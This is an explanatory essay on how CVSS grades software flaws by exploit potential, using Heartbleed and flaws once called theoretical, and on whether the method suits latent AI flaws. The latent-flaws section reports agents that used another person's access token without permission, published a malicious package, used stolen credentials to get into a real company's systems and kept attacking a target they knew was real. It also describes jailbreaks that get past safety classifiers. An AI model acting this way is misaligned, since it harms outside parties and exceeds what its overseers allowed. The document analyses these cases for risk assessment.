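# Software vulnerability scoring as a precedent for grading latent AI flaws by exploit potential

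## Software flaws, exploits and severity scores

Vulnerability scoring grades a software flaw by how much harm an attacker could do with it. Security teams use the grades to decide what to fix first, and they usually have to grade a flaw before anyone has exploited it. The most widely used scheme, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), rates flaws from 0 to 10. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now have to make similar judgments about weaknesses that do little harm at present but might do a great deal once their systems are more capable. Software security is an obvious place to look for a method because it has long experience of grading harm that has not happened yet.

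A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that someone could use to break its security. An exploit is a working method, often a small program, that uses the vulnerability to cause an effect the system's owner did not allow. A vulnerability can sit in a program for years without an exploit because nobody has noticed it or nobody has worked out how to use it. Security people often call a flaw "theoretical" when no one has shown a working exploit, or when they think the flaw can't be used in practice. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw, but it protects only the machines whose owners install it.

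### One flaw from discovery to patch

Heartbleed, a serious but simple flaw that became public on 7 April 2014, was in OpenSSL, a free code library that websites and other services use to encrypt their traffic. OpenSSL had a "heartbeat" function for keeping a connection open. One computer sends a short message and a number giving its length, and the other sends the same message back. The faulty code never checked the number against the message's actual length. A computer that sent one byte but gave the length as 64 kilobytes got back its byte followed by nearly 64 kilobytes of whatever was next to it in the other machine's memory, which could include passwords or secret encryption keys. The official advisory, as quoted in eWeek's *Heartbleed Saga Continues*, attributed the flaw to "a missing bounds check". Anyone who understood that error could write an exploit with little further work, because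 it only had to send a false length, read the reply and repeat.

*The Human Side of Heartbleed* (Schneier, 2014) traces the bug to a mistake made in 2011 by a German graduate student, one of OpenSSL's unpaid volunteers. A British consultant approved the change. Thousands of large companies then ran the code without reviewing it closely enough to see the problem. Neel Mehta of Google's security team found the bug around 21 March 2014 and reported it on 1 April. Two days later, researchers at Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, found it independently.

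Google patched most of its services before Heartbleed was announced, according to Nextgov's *Google Knew About Heartbleed and Didn’t Tell the Government* (2014), and a handful of other companies had advance notice. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, warned several other Linux distributors only hours ahead, according to bennyboy64's *Heartbleed Disclosure Timeline Revealed*, which summarizes reporting by the *Sydney Morning Herald*. On 7 April OpenSSL published the advisory and a corrected version that discards any heartbeat whose stated length does not fit the message. Every owner of an affected machine then had to install the patch, while attackers could use the advisory to write an exploit.

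Heartbleed's formal name is CVE-2014-0160. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue that gives each known vulnerability an identifier. According to the CVE Program's *About CVE*, security professionals use the records to make sure they are discussing the same issue. NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* describes how a flaw is added. The MITRE corporation has maintained the catalogue since 1999 with US government sponsorship, and it shares the work of assigning identifiers with authorised organisations around the world, many of them software makers. Whoever found the flaw asks one of these bodies for an identifier. The record must describe the type of flaw, the product's maker and the affected code. The assigning body can reserve a number while it waits for details, or reject the request. If the maker disputes that the flaw is real, the entry can carry a "disputed"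 tag. A flaw is listed because someone has found it, whether or not anyone has used it in an attack.

The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) provides some of the information that a hospital or bank needs, beyond the catalogue entry itself, to decide how to respond to a flaw. Staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government agency that runs the database, use public information to add a category of weakness, a list of the affected products and, where the record has none, a CVSS score. A second member of the team checks the result.

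Until recently NIST aimed to do this for every CVE, but it could not keep up with the volume. NIST (2026) reported that submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. Its staff processed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, more than in any earlier year, but the backlog kept growing. Since 15 April 2026 NIST has prioritised software that the federal government uses, software that it classes as critical, and flaws in the catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV) kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA. It has also stopped routinely adding its own score where the submitting organisation has already given one. For many flaws, the only official score may now come from whoever filed the record, which can be the company that wrote the faulty software.

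### Severity, likelihood and damage

People who ask "how bad is this flaw?" may be asking about its severity, its likelihood or its damage. Severity is how bad exploitation would be. Likelihood is the chance that someone will exploit the flaw within some period. Damage is the harm exploitation has caused so far. The same flaw can rate high on one of these and low on another.

Christopher Robinson, in a post for Red Hat, illustrates the difference between severity and risk with a loose rug in the living room, which could make someone slip and break a hip. Robinson ran the rug through the CVSS calculator, half in jest, and got a severity of 7.3 out of 10. A friend's rug with grips on the underside scored 4.6, and another that was nailed to the floor scored 0. These scores don't measure how likely a fall is. If the first rug were moved to an attic that nobody visits, its severity would stay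 the same, because a fall there would still break a hip, but the likelihood of a fall would drop to almost nothing. A rug can also have a high score without having caused any damage. Robinson defines risk as the potential for loss if a threat exploits a vulnerability, which depends on both how bad the fall would be and how likely it is, and insists that a CVSS score does not measure risk.

FIRST, the international association of security response teams that owns CVSS, agrees. A heading in its *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) states that the Base score "Measures Severity, not Risk". The Base score is the part of a CVSS rating meant to stay constant over time and across users. NIST supplies only Base scores, which cover the "innate characteristics" of a flaw and leave out anything that changes with outside events. FIRST's rules for version 3.1 also require scorers to assume an attacker with advanced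 knowledge of the target's weaknesses, including its usual configuration and default defences, a requirement repeated in *Measuring the severity of vulnerabilities* from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. The score does not account for how many such attackers exist or whether any of them are interested in the particular target.

On the day Heartbleed became public, its severity was high because anyone on the internet could read the memory of many servers. Attacks were almost certain once the advisory was out, but almost no damage had been recorded. The Illawarra Mercury, an Australian newspaper, reported that Google had not seen anyone use the flaw in real attacks. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had evidence of one possible case from the previous November. Bloomberg reported that the US National Security Agency had known of the flaw for at least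 two years, which the agency denied. Within days of publication, a thief had used Heartbleed to take taxpayers' data from Canada's revenue agency.

If a security team had graded Heartbleed by the damage it had caused, the grade would have been zero in 2012 and 2013, and zero or very near it on the morning of 7 April 2014. It would have started to rise only once the thefts began. Grading by damage gives every unexploited flaw a zero, so a flaw that would open a bank's servers to strangers gets the same grade as one that would crash a calculator. The team would have no basis for choosing which to fix first while it could still prevent the loss.

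A record of zero damage can also be wrong, because it includes only the attacks that somebody noticed. A Heartbleed attack looked like ordinary traffic to most servers and left no entry in their usual logs, so "no known damage" could mean either that nobody had attacked or that nobody had looked. Damage records are still important for checking afterwards whether the right flaws received high severity grades, but they cannot replace the grades.

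### Latent flaws in AI systems

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to respond to text with a fitting continuation or answer. An agent is a language model connected to tools by software. The software lets the model run commands, open web pages or send messages, then returns the results so that it can choose its next step. Without tools, a language model only produces text, and a person must carry out any action based on it.

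A latent AI flaw is a weakness or tendency in an AI system that does little harm now but could do more if the system became more capable or gained more access.

One is a safeguard that people can get past. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and some add classifiers, separate programs that check requests and block the risky ones. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model past its safeguards, for instance by presenting a forbidden request as fiction. In November 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released the same underlying model under two names, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 is open to the public, and its classifiers block high-risk cybersecurity work such as writing exploits, along with most biology research. When they block a request, an older Claude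 model answers instead. Claude Mythos 5.2 has looser limits, and organisations must apply to use it.

This arrangement makes it unusually easy to see what an attacker gains from a jailbreak. Someone who gets past Fable's classifiers gets roughly the capabilities Anthropic gives approved users of Mythos. How much those capabilities help depends on the model, not the classifiers. In Anthropic's test on 1,829 previously published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them again, compared with 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, another recent Anthropic model, with its safeguards off. A jailbreak of a weak model gives an attacker little help with hacking. If the same jailbreak still works on a successor several generations later, the flaw is unchanged but the consequences may be far more serious. AI developers have begun to draw up severity scales for jailbreaks with this sort of problem in mind.

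The other example is an agent that uses credentials (passwords, keys or access tokens) it was not given. Papirus's *Claude Opus 4.6 is Smarter — and Harder to Monitor* describes an internal test in which an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 was assigned to submit a code change but was not logged in. Without asking the user for a login, it searched the machine, found someone else's access token and used it. Nobody had attacked the system or tricked the agent, and no damage resulted. In the safety report published with the model, Anthropic noted an increase in "overly agentic behavior" of this general sort but judged that it was not enough to affect the release decision.

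The same behavior has gone further on systems outside the company. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes agents doing a hacking exercise on machines that were connected to the internet by mistake. One agent, running on Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package on a public registry, and fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. One of them belonged to a security company. The package sent back that company's credentials, and the agent used them to get into more of its systems. A fourth case came to light with Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). SecurityWeek reports that an early version of Opus 4.6 found a stored password on an outsider's machine and used it to gain administrator-level access.

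These incidents are weaker evidence of a settled tendency than they may seem. The agents had instructions to break into something, and their prompt wrongly stated that they had no internet access. They also ran without the safeguards that ship with the public models. Anthropic regards the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That seems fair for at least the package case, where the agent convinced itself that everything it touched was part of the simulation. It fits less well in another case, where Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. Damage records would have been little help either way, because the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach at first had not noticed the intrusions.

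A jailbreak requires a person who wants something the developer has forbidden, whereas an agent may take a password without authorization even when no person intends harm. Anthropic draws a similar distinction in its own testing, where "misaligned behavior" covers both a model's own acts, such as deception, and its cooperation with a user's misuse. Software scoring assumes an attacker, so it fits the jailbreak more easily and will need some adapting to cover the agent's behaviour.

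Both share a harder problem with time. Heartbleed was exploitable from the day the faulty version of OpenSSL was released in 2012. Anyone who had read the code carefully could have written an exploit that same day with existing tools, but nobody knew whether anyone would. A person scoring such a flaw works out what a well-informed attacker of the present day could do.

Part of what would make a latent AI flaw dangerous does not exist yet. It may be the skill of a later model behind the same leaky safeguard, or the access a company will give its agents in two years. When an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files outside it, Anthropic rated the incident "low severity". That may well be right for that model reading those files, but the right grade for the tendency depends on which future the scorer assumes. A scorer who counts only what present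 systems can do will give low grades until the capability arrives, which brings back much of the problem with grading by damage. If the scorer instead allows any imaginable capability, almost every flaw will be rated catastrophic and the scale will no longer rank them. Software flaws are graded against attackers who exist now, and it is unclear whether the same method can work for flaws whose harm depends on future capabilities.

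## How CVSS turns a potential exploit into a number

A CVSS score starts from judgments about what an attacker would need to exploit a flaw and what they would gain. The rules for making those judgments, and the formula that combines them, are good evidence of what the designers wanted to measure and what they chose to leave out.

### From version 1 to version 4.0

Before CVSS, security organisations each had their own scale. *A Complete Guide to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (Mell, Scarfone and Romanosky, 2007) lists several. CERT/CC, a security coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, scored flaws from 0 to 180, based partly on whether the internet's infrastructure was at risk. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, considered whether the weakness was present in default configurations. Microsoft's proprietary scheme rated the difficulty of exploitation and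 the overall impact. The guide calls these scales useful but criticises them for assuming that a flaw would do the same harm to every person and organisation.

CVSS began as a project of the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advises the US president. The security company CrowdStrike dates the project to 2005, but FIRST dates the first release to 2004. The first version already separated the flaw itself from the circumstances around it, but its definitions were loose, according to Kaspersky's *All about CVSS*. Mell and Scarfone (2007), in *Improving the Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, scored a large set of flaws with it and found it useful but deficient as a measure of impact. Both then worked on version 2, and Reid, Mell and Scarfone (2007) explained the changes in *CVSS-SIG Version 2 History*. The SIG is the special interest group of FIRST volunteers who maintain the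 system.

Version 2, released in 2007, introduced the vector string, a line of abbreviations that records every judgment behind a score. FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the vector too, so readers who disagree with the score can see which judgment led to it. The same year, the payment-card industry added CVSS to its security standard. A merchant could not comply while any of its systems had a flaw scoring 4.0 or more, so a difference of a tenth of a point could cost the merchant money.

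Version 3.0 followed in June 2015, according to The Hacker News' *CVSS 4.0 Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023). It added a way to record damage that spreads beyond the faulty program. Version 3.1, in 2019, clarified the wording without adding metrics. Version 4.0, released on 1 November 2023, rearranged the metrics and replaced the formula. Kaspersky notes that many software makers and vulnerability databases have been slow to move to it and still publish 3.1 scores.

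### What the scorer has to judge

CVSS groups its metrics by who can assess them. The software's maker, or someone scoring on its behalf, fills in the Base metrics, which describe the flaw. The Threat metrics, called Temporal before version 4.0, cover the current state of attacks. The Environmental metrics let each organisation adjust the score for its own defences and for how much it depends on the affected machine. Version 4.0 also has Supplemental metrics, which record facts such as whether an attacker could automate the whole attack but don't affect the score.

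The Base metrics are the only compulsory ones. There are eight in version 3.1 and eleven in version 4.0.

| Base metric | What the scorer judges | Version 3.1 values and weights | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | How close the attacker must get | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.20 | Same four values |
| Attack Complexity | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77, High 0.44 | Low, High, but only for the work of getting past security defences |
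| Attack Requirements | Whether the target must happen to be in a particular state | Part of Attack Complexity | None, Present |
| Privileges Required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 | Same three values |
| User Interaction | Whether another person must do something | None 0.85, Required 0.62 | None, Passive, Active |
| Scope | Whether damage crosses into a system under separate control | Unchanged, Changed (selects the formula) | Gone; scorers rate the other systems directly |
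| Confidentiality | How much secret information leaks | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 | Same values, once for the faulty system and once for others |
| Integrity | How much the attacker can alter | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 | Same, twice |
| Availability | How far the attacker can shut the system down | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 | Same, twice |

"Adjacent" means the attacker must be on the same local network or within Bluetooth range. "Local" means the attacker must work on the machine itself or trick its user into opening a file. Attack Complexity was split after a complaint that version 3.1 lowered a flaw's score by the same amount for two very different obstacles. Defeating a defence that shuffles a program's position in memory is much harder than repeating an attack until the timing happens to work. The new User Interaction values separate a victim who only views a web page from one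 who clicks through a security warning.

CVSS's designers chose to rate impact in terms of information and machines. The version 3.1 specification from FIRST puts monetary losses, the number of customers affected and threats to life or property outside the system's scope. Version 4.0 lets organisations record a danger to people, but the Base score still leaves it out.

Scorers count only the impact that the flaw adds. If an attacker must already be able to read a file, and the attack lets them write to it as well, the scorer records a loss of integrity but no loss of confidentiality. FIRST says the Base score measures severity, but the Attack Vector metric also slightly reflects likelihood. FIRST ranks network flaws highest because more people could attack across a network than could get physical access to the device.

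### The arithmetic behind a 9.8

Suppose anyone on the internet can take complete control of a server, including reading and changing everything on it and switching it off. The attack needs no login or help from a user, and it works every time. In CVSS version 3.1, the vector for this flaw begins AV:N/AC:L, for a Network attack of Low complexity, and ends C:H/I:H/A:H, for three High losses. The part in between records that the attacker needs no privileges and no user's help, and that Scope is Unchanged. The score calculation has two halves.

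The first half is impact. The formula combines the three losses into an impact sub-score, then multiplies by a constant:

Impact sub-score = 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) = 0.915

Impact = 6.42 × 0.915 = 5.87

Because of how the losses multiply, each further loss adds less than the one before. One High loss gives 0.56, two give 0.81 and three give 0.915. A flaw that leaks every secret on the server but does nothing else therefore has about 61% of the maximum impact.

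The second half is exploitability, which multiplies the four weights for how easy the attack is:

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

The Base score is the sum, 9.76, rounded up to the next tenth, giving 9.8. That is "critical" on FIRST's scale: 0.1 to 3.9 is low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high and 9.0 to 10.0 critical. A higher score is possible only if Scope changes, in which case a second formula applies, with somewhat larger constants, smaller penalties for needing privileges and a cap at 10. A flaw with no impact scores 0, however easy it is to exploit.

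The formula adds exploitability and impact, whereas an estimate of expected loss would multiply the chance of an attack by the damage, so a nearly impossible attack would come out near zero. Under CVSS, a flaw that gives an attacker the same total control still scores 6.0 even if the attacker must touch the machine, already hold administrator rights, get a user's help and overcome difficult conditions, which together reduce exploitability to 0.12. A Base score in effect measures how bad a successful attack would be, with a discount for difficulty that can't exceed about four points.

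The constants that produce a score such as 9.8 come from expert judgment and have no physical meaning. FIRST's special interest group took real vulnerabilities, recorded their metric values and used its judgment to place them in severity bands. The consultancy Deloitte & Touche then helped the group adjust the constants until the formula roughly reproduced the bands. They accepted errors of up to half a point, so in FIRST's example a "high" combination might score anywhere from 6.6 to 9.3. The process FIRST describes does not use recorded attacks or losses.

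### Heartbleed at 5.0, 7.5 and 8.7

Under CVSS version 2, Heartbleed scored 5.0, a medium rating. *CVE-2014-0160* (2014), from Croatia's national response team, CERT.hr, lists an exploitability subscore of 10.0, the maximum, and an impact subscore of only 2.9. It rates the loss of confidentiality as "partial" and the losses of integrity and availability as "none".

INCIBE's *CVE-2014-0160* (2014) lists Heartbleed's version 2 score of 5.0 beside a version 3.x score of 7.5, which is rated High. Heartbleed's exploitability is 3.89, the same as that of the worst-case server flaw. Its only loss is rated High, which gives an impact of 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60. Before rounding, the two add up to 7.48, which rounds up to 7.5.

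Nearly all of the difference between Heartbleed's scores under versions 2 and 3.1 comes from the rating for confidentiality loss, and little of it comes from the new formula. The rating changed because the definitions of the rating levels changed. Heartbleed would have scored 7.8 under version 2 if scorers had been able to rate the loss Complete, and it would score 5.3 under version 3.1 if they rated it Low.

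In version 2, a complete loss of confidentiality meant that the attacker could read all of the system's data. A Heartbleed attacker got whatever was next to the message in memory and had no control over what that was, which nearly matches the definition of a partial loss. The CVE entry mentions the theft of private keys, but the rules let scorers count only how much leaked, not how valuable it was. Version 3 added a second way to reach a High rating, which applies when the attacker gets only some restricted information but its disclosure has a "direct, serious impact". One of FIRST's two examples is the private encryption keys of a web server, so someone in the group probably had Heartbleed in mind.

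Version 4.0 changes the score again, to 8.7 in the security company Mend.io's *CVE-2014-0160* (2014) entry. The code, the error and the attack are the same for all three scores.

An attacker who had stolen a server's keys or an administrator's password could then alter data, but the vector's integrity rating is still "none". FIRST wants scorers to rate only the outcome they are confident the attacker can reach.

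### The reasonable worst case

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) illustrates that limit with two flaws that expose an administrator's password. In the first, a stranger obtains the password by sending a request to a web server. The scorer should record only a loss of confidentiality, because nobody knows whether the stranger can reach a login prompt to use it. In the second, someone with an ordinary account on a machine obtains the same password. That person can clearly log out and log back in as the administrator, so the scorer records a total loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability.

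CVSS scores a vulnerability by its reasonable worst case, which FIRST defines as a plausible route to exploitation after discounting unlikely routes with extreme consequences. It is a scenario that an experienced analyst could reasonably foresee and would want a security team to deal with, rather than a prediction. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* emphasizes "reasonable" and ties it to how people typically deploy and attack the product.

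Scoring a flaw in a software library requires assumptions about how the library is used. The author of an image-conversion library can't know which programs use it, but it is reasonable to expect that some accept pictures from strangers over the internet and pass them to the library without checks. The scorer should therefore choose Network as the attack vector and assume that the code runs with high privileges. Anyone who builds the library into a product then has to score the flaw again for that product. The attack vector is Local if the program opens only local files, and the score is 0 if it never calls the faulty function.

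When an attack works only in a particular configuration, scorers must assume that the target has that configuration, even if a typical deployment does not. A flaw that affects one installation in a thousand therefore gets the same Base score as an otherwise identical flaw that affects them all, because no metric measures the share of exposed machines.

Under CVSS 3.1, scorers must assume that the attacker has already found the flaw, and under version 4.0 that the attacker has "perfect knowledge" of it, so the difficulty of finding the flaw does not affect the score. No metric covers the attacker's skill either. An attack that succeeds repeatably is rated Low complexity even if only a handful of people could carry it out. FIRST's glossary defines an attacker as a human person, which leaves no obvious place for an AI agent that takes a password on its own behalf.

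CVSS rates flaws one at a time, although real attacks often combine them. FIRST's user guide includes an optional method for scoring these chains. Suppose one flaw lets a remote attacker run code with minor effects, and another lets an ordinary user of the machine take it over completely. The scorer may rate the pair by combining the first flaw's ease of exploitation with the second's impact. The chain scores higher than either flaw alone, and the individual scores don't change. A modest score on a single flaw is therefore a poor guide to what it could contribute to a larger attack.

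Software makers often announce a flaw but withhold the details. Under the policy in NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*, analysts then assume the worst for whatever is missing, so a flaw announced with no details gets a 10.0. This rule is cruder than the reasonable worst case, where FIRST asks scorers to discount far-fetched outcomes of a flaw they understand. The NVD's rule is for flaws its analysts don't understand, and it errs towards a high score. That is defensible, since a low score might lead people to ignore something serious, and a high one gives makers a reason to disclose more. But a reader who sees only a 10.0 can't tell whether the flaw is catastrophic or the maker withheld the details.

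### Ranking by experts in version 4.0

With more metrics, version 4.0 allows about 15 million combinations once the Threat and Environmental values are included. Nobody could ask volunteers to rank them all, so the special interest group sorted them into sets whose members looked about equally severe. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), the version 4.0 specification, calls each set a MacroVector. The sorting uses a few broad levels:

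- three levels for how easily an attacker can reach the target, from Attack Vector, Privileges Required and User Interaction
- two for Attack Complexity and Attack Requirements together
- five for damage to the faulty system, combined with how much its owner needs it
- three for damage to other systems
- three for the state of known exploits

Multiplying these gives 3 × 2 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 270 sets. Experts then compared pairs of sets and judged which was more severe. The group used these judgments to rate the sets with the Elo method, which ranks chess players from their match results. A set wins when an expert judges it the more severe of the two, and the gap between two ratings predicts how often an expert would pick the higher-rated set.

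To turn the ranking into scores, the group first had to set the boundaries between low, medium, high and critical. Five of its thirty or more members marked where they thought the boundaries fell, and the group averaged their answers. A clustering procedure then fitted the sets in each band to the scores available there, keeping sets with similar ratings together. The most severe combination in a set gets the set's score, and milder combinations get slightly less, in proportion to how many steps below it they are.

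The server flaw that scored 9.8 under version 3.1 scores 9.3 under version 4.0. It is at the most severe level for reach, complexity and damage to the server itself, but it harms no other system, and version 4.0 reserves its highest scores for flaws that do. Heartbleed has the same levels except for damage to the faulty system, which is one level lower.

The remaining level comes from Exploit Maturity, now the only Threat metric. "Attacked" means someone has reported attacks or tools exist to make them easy. "Proof-of-Concept" means demonstration code is public but the scorer knows of no such attacks or tools. "Unreported" means the scorer knows of none of these. If the scorer leaves the metric blank, the calculation treats the flaw as Attacked.

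Version 3.1 had a similar metric, but it had little effect on scores. A flaw with no exploit, or only a "theoretical" one, had its score multiplied by 0.91, which takes a 9.8 down to 9.0 and leaves it critical. FIRST wanted the new version to answer complaints that scores were too high, and it can lower them a lot. Its implementation guide gives the example of a flaw that lets an attacker take complete control of a network device, with a Base score of 9.3. When the owner enters a set of defences, including a firewall and an intrusion prevention system, the score drops to 5.4. Adding that nobody has reported an exploit takes it to 2.0. The flaw's rating falls from critical to low, but much of that drop depends on the defences being as good as the owner believes.

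When threat information is left blank, CVSS scores a vulnerability as if a working exploit existed. The NVD and most software makers publish only Base scores, which leave it blank, and FIRST estimates that only 3 to 5% of CVEs have known exploits. Nearly every published score is therefore based on an exploit that, as far as anyone knows, doesn't exist. FIRST leaves it to the organisations that use the software to correct the scores with threat intelligence, meaning information about what attackers are doing.

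CVSS sensibly requires an organisation that hasn't looked for exploits to assume the worst, but lets one that has looked and found nothing lower the score. This solves only part of the problem posed by Heartbleed's lack of recorded damage, because attacks that leave no trace still count as unreported. The score also depends on whose information the organisation buys or trusts, so two careful teams may score the same flaw differently on the same day.

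### Arithmetic on ordered categories

The best-known technical objection to the formula came from CERT/CC, in a 2018 white paper by Jonathan Spring and four co-authors, *Towards Improving CVSS*. Spring, Hatleback and colleagues returned to the subject in a 2021 journal article, *Time to Change the CVSS?* The objection is that the metric values are ordered categories. High is worse than Low and Low is worse than None, but the definitions don't establish by how much. The formula nonetheless assigns them 0.56, 0.22 and 0, then multiplies and adds these numbers as if they were lengths or weights. FIRST had published neither a sufficient argument for the numbers nor the data behind them.

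The numeric weights that CVSS assigns to its categories can change which of two flaws ranks as worse. Heartbleed, with one High loss, scores 7.5, and a similar flaw with three Low losses scores 7.3. If the weight for Low were raised from 0.22 to 0.25, the second flaw would score 7.6 and rank above Heartbleed, even though the categories' definitions and order would be the same.

FIRST defends its choice by appealing to expert judgment. If experienced people agree that the one High loss is worse, then 0.22 is a better choice than 0.25 because it reproduces their view. Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the CVSS Base Score Equation*, tested how well the version 3 formula reproduces expert opinion. They recorded the maintainers' opinions about which combinations were more severe, then measured how far the formula's scores were from the nearest scores that fully agreed with those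 opinions. The average distance was 0.13 points and the largest was 0.40. They also put the real acceptable deviation at 0.20 points, well below the 0.5 that FIRST had allowed.

That is a good result, and because Spring is a co-author, it is harder to dismiss as the maintainers grading their own work. It rebuts the charge that the constants are arbitrary, but it doesn't show that the maintainers' opinions about harm are right, since the study only compared the formula with those opinions. Errors of that size are also large enough to hide the difference between 7.3 and 7.5.

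Art Manion and Allen Householder, who co-wrote the white paper, are among the group members FIRST thanks for version 4.0, and parts of the new method seem to respond to the paper. Version 4.0 drops the weights and instead has experts compare whole sets of metric combinations directly, a procedure FIRST has described step by step. This is a much sounder way to derive a ranking from ordered categories.

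Some of the old arithmetic remains. The method places a combination within its set by counting steps, and a step from High to Low counts the same as one from Low to None. The borders between bands are averages of positions in a ranking. FIRST intends the adjustment within a set to be no larger than the experts' own uncertainty, so the effect on scores is probably small. The choice of sets, which the group made before the experts compared anything, is a bigger assumption. For example, Heartbleed is in the same set as a flaw that leaks just as much, lets the attacker alter some data and also shuts the server down, but no expert ranked the two against each other.

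The more serious difficulty is that the final number doesn't measure how much worse one flaw is than another. An Elo gap reflects how reliably experts agree about which of two sets is worse, so it would be just as wide if they all thought one set slightly worse as if they all thought it enormously worse. The procedure then fits the ranking into bands of unequal size, with 39 possible scores in low and only 11 in critical. So the step from 5 to 6 needn't be the same size as the step from 9 to 10, and an 8 isn't twice as bad as a 4. A company that averages the scores of all its unpatched flaws, or tracks their total from month to month, is doing the kind of arithmetic that Spring and colleagues warned about, but on the finished scores.

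Version 4.0 therefore answers the objection for the ranking but not for the decimal scores. CERT/CC seems to take a similar view. Its software for making decisions about vulnerabilities includes version 4.0 as a table that gives a rating of low, medium, high or critical, with no numerical score. SSVC, CERT/CC's own alternative to CVSS, goes further and gives an action to take.

### A score that should not change

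FIRST describes the Base metrics as "constant over time and across user environments". A maker can score a flaw once, on the day it is announced, only because later events don't affect the score. Factors that vary go in the other metric groups, which someone else fills in.

Heartbleed's three scores don't directly contradict the claim, because the scoring rules changed. FIRST's user guide makes a larger exception by allowing separate Base scores for the same flaw on different platforms, since it may be easy to exploit on an old operating system and hard on a newer one with better built-in protection. If a maker publishes only one score, it must be the highest. The score therefore depends on both the flaw and its platform, which can change over time.

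The claim that a Base score is permanent is weakest for Attack Complexity. In version 3.1, a scorer who rates it High is judging, from the methods known at the time, that an attacker can't expect to succeed at will. Someone may later publish a technique that works on every attempt. The Threat metrics can record that an exploit exists, but the original difficulty rating would now be wrong. Whoever maintains the record must then either leave the false rating in place or revise a score that was supposed to be permanent. For a remote flaw that gives complete control of a server, changing the rating from High to Low raises the Base score from 8.1 to 9.8.

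## Case histories of flaws called theoretical

Rating a flaw's Attack Complexity too high lowers its score by a point or two. Deciding that nobody can exploit it lowers the score to 0, because the bug then counts as having no security impact, and it may never get a CVE. People who decide this tend to call the flaw theoretical. One demonstration refutes the claim that nobody could build a working exploit, but testing the claim that no attacker would bother to use one requires waiting to see what attackers do.

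### Apache, June 2002

On 17 June 2002 the developers of Apache, a popular program for running websites, announced a bug in its handling of "chunked" requests, which arrive in pieces with the size of each piece stated in advance. A malformed request made the server copy far more data than it had room for. Cox (2002) reported in *Apache httpd* that an attacker could take control on Windows and probably could on 64-bit machines. On 32-bit Unix systems, which included Linux on the ordinary PCs of the time, the process handling the request would crash and Apache would start another.

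Apache had rushed out the bulletin because Internet Security Systems (ISS), a security company, had published the same bug that day. ISS's research team disagreed with Apache about 64-bit machines and was even more certain that the bug could not give an outsider remote access to any system except Windows. ISS X-Force (2002) argued that the faulty code always copied at least two gigabytes, and that the copy would crash unless Apache had that much room on the stack, the area of memory it was writing to. The team called that "an impossibility". Red Hat likewise told customers that an outsider could not use the bug to get into its 32-bit Linux.

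Two days later a group calling itself GOBBLES Security posted a working exploit for OpenBSD, another Unix system, on 32-bit PCs. The group wrote in *Remote Apache 1.3.x Exploit* (2002) that it had modified the exploit to convince the "experts" that they were wrong. On 20 June the Apache Software Foundation (2002) withdrew its reassurance. Quirks in how some 32-bit systems worked made them exploitable, exploits were circulating, and the foundation now rated the risk high. ISS's reasoning may well have held for a typical system, but the exploit ran on an atypical one.

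The public label lasted two days, but it may have been wrong from the start. Dyck (2002) reports in *A Bad, Bad Situation* that the group posted a second exploit on 22 June and claimed to have spent two months working out attacks on Linux and Solaris as well. If that claim is true, outsiders were already building the attack while the experts were ruling it out. By early July the Linux news site LWN was warning, in *Apache 'chunk handling' vulnerability* (2002), of a worm (a program that spreads by itself from machine to machine) that used the flaw but infected only servers running FreeBSD. Datamation quoted a member of the ISS team as pointing out that nobody had yet publicly proved Linux or Solaris exploitable. Red Hat's narrow claim about its own product therefore lasted longer than the general one.

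### One byte in glibc

Nearly every program on a Linux machine uses glibc, the GNU C library. On 13 July 2014 Tavis Ormandy of Project Zero, Google's team for finding flaws in widely used software, reported a small mistake in it. When glibc built a certain file name, it reserved one byte too few and wrote a single zero just outside the reserved space. Ormandy's report, *glibc locale issues* (2014), included a short command that made pkexec, a program that runs with administrator rights, crash with corrupted memory.

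Some people doubted that the bug could be exploited because the stray byte landed in the data glibc uses to manage memory, and newer versions had checks meant to catch such damage. Florian Weimer of Red Hat's security team first judged the bug "not exploitable", adding that Ormandy disagreed and was usually right. On 29 July Ormandy replied that people had already got past the checks in similar cases. Weimer (2014) replied in *__gconv_translit_find* less than two hours later, agreeing that 32-bit machines were at risk and saying he didn't know why he had disregarded them.

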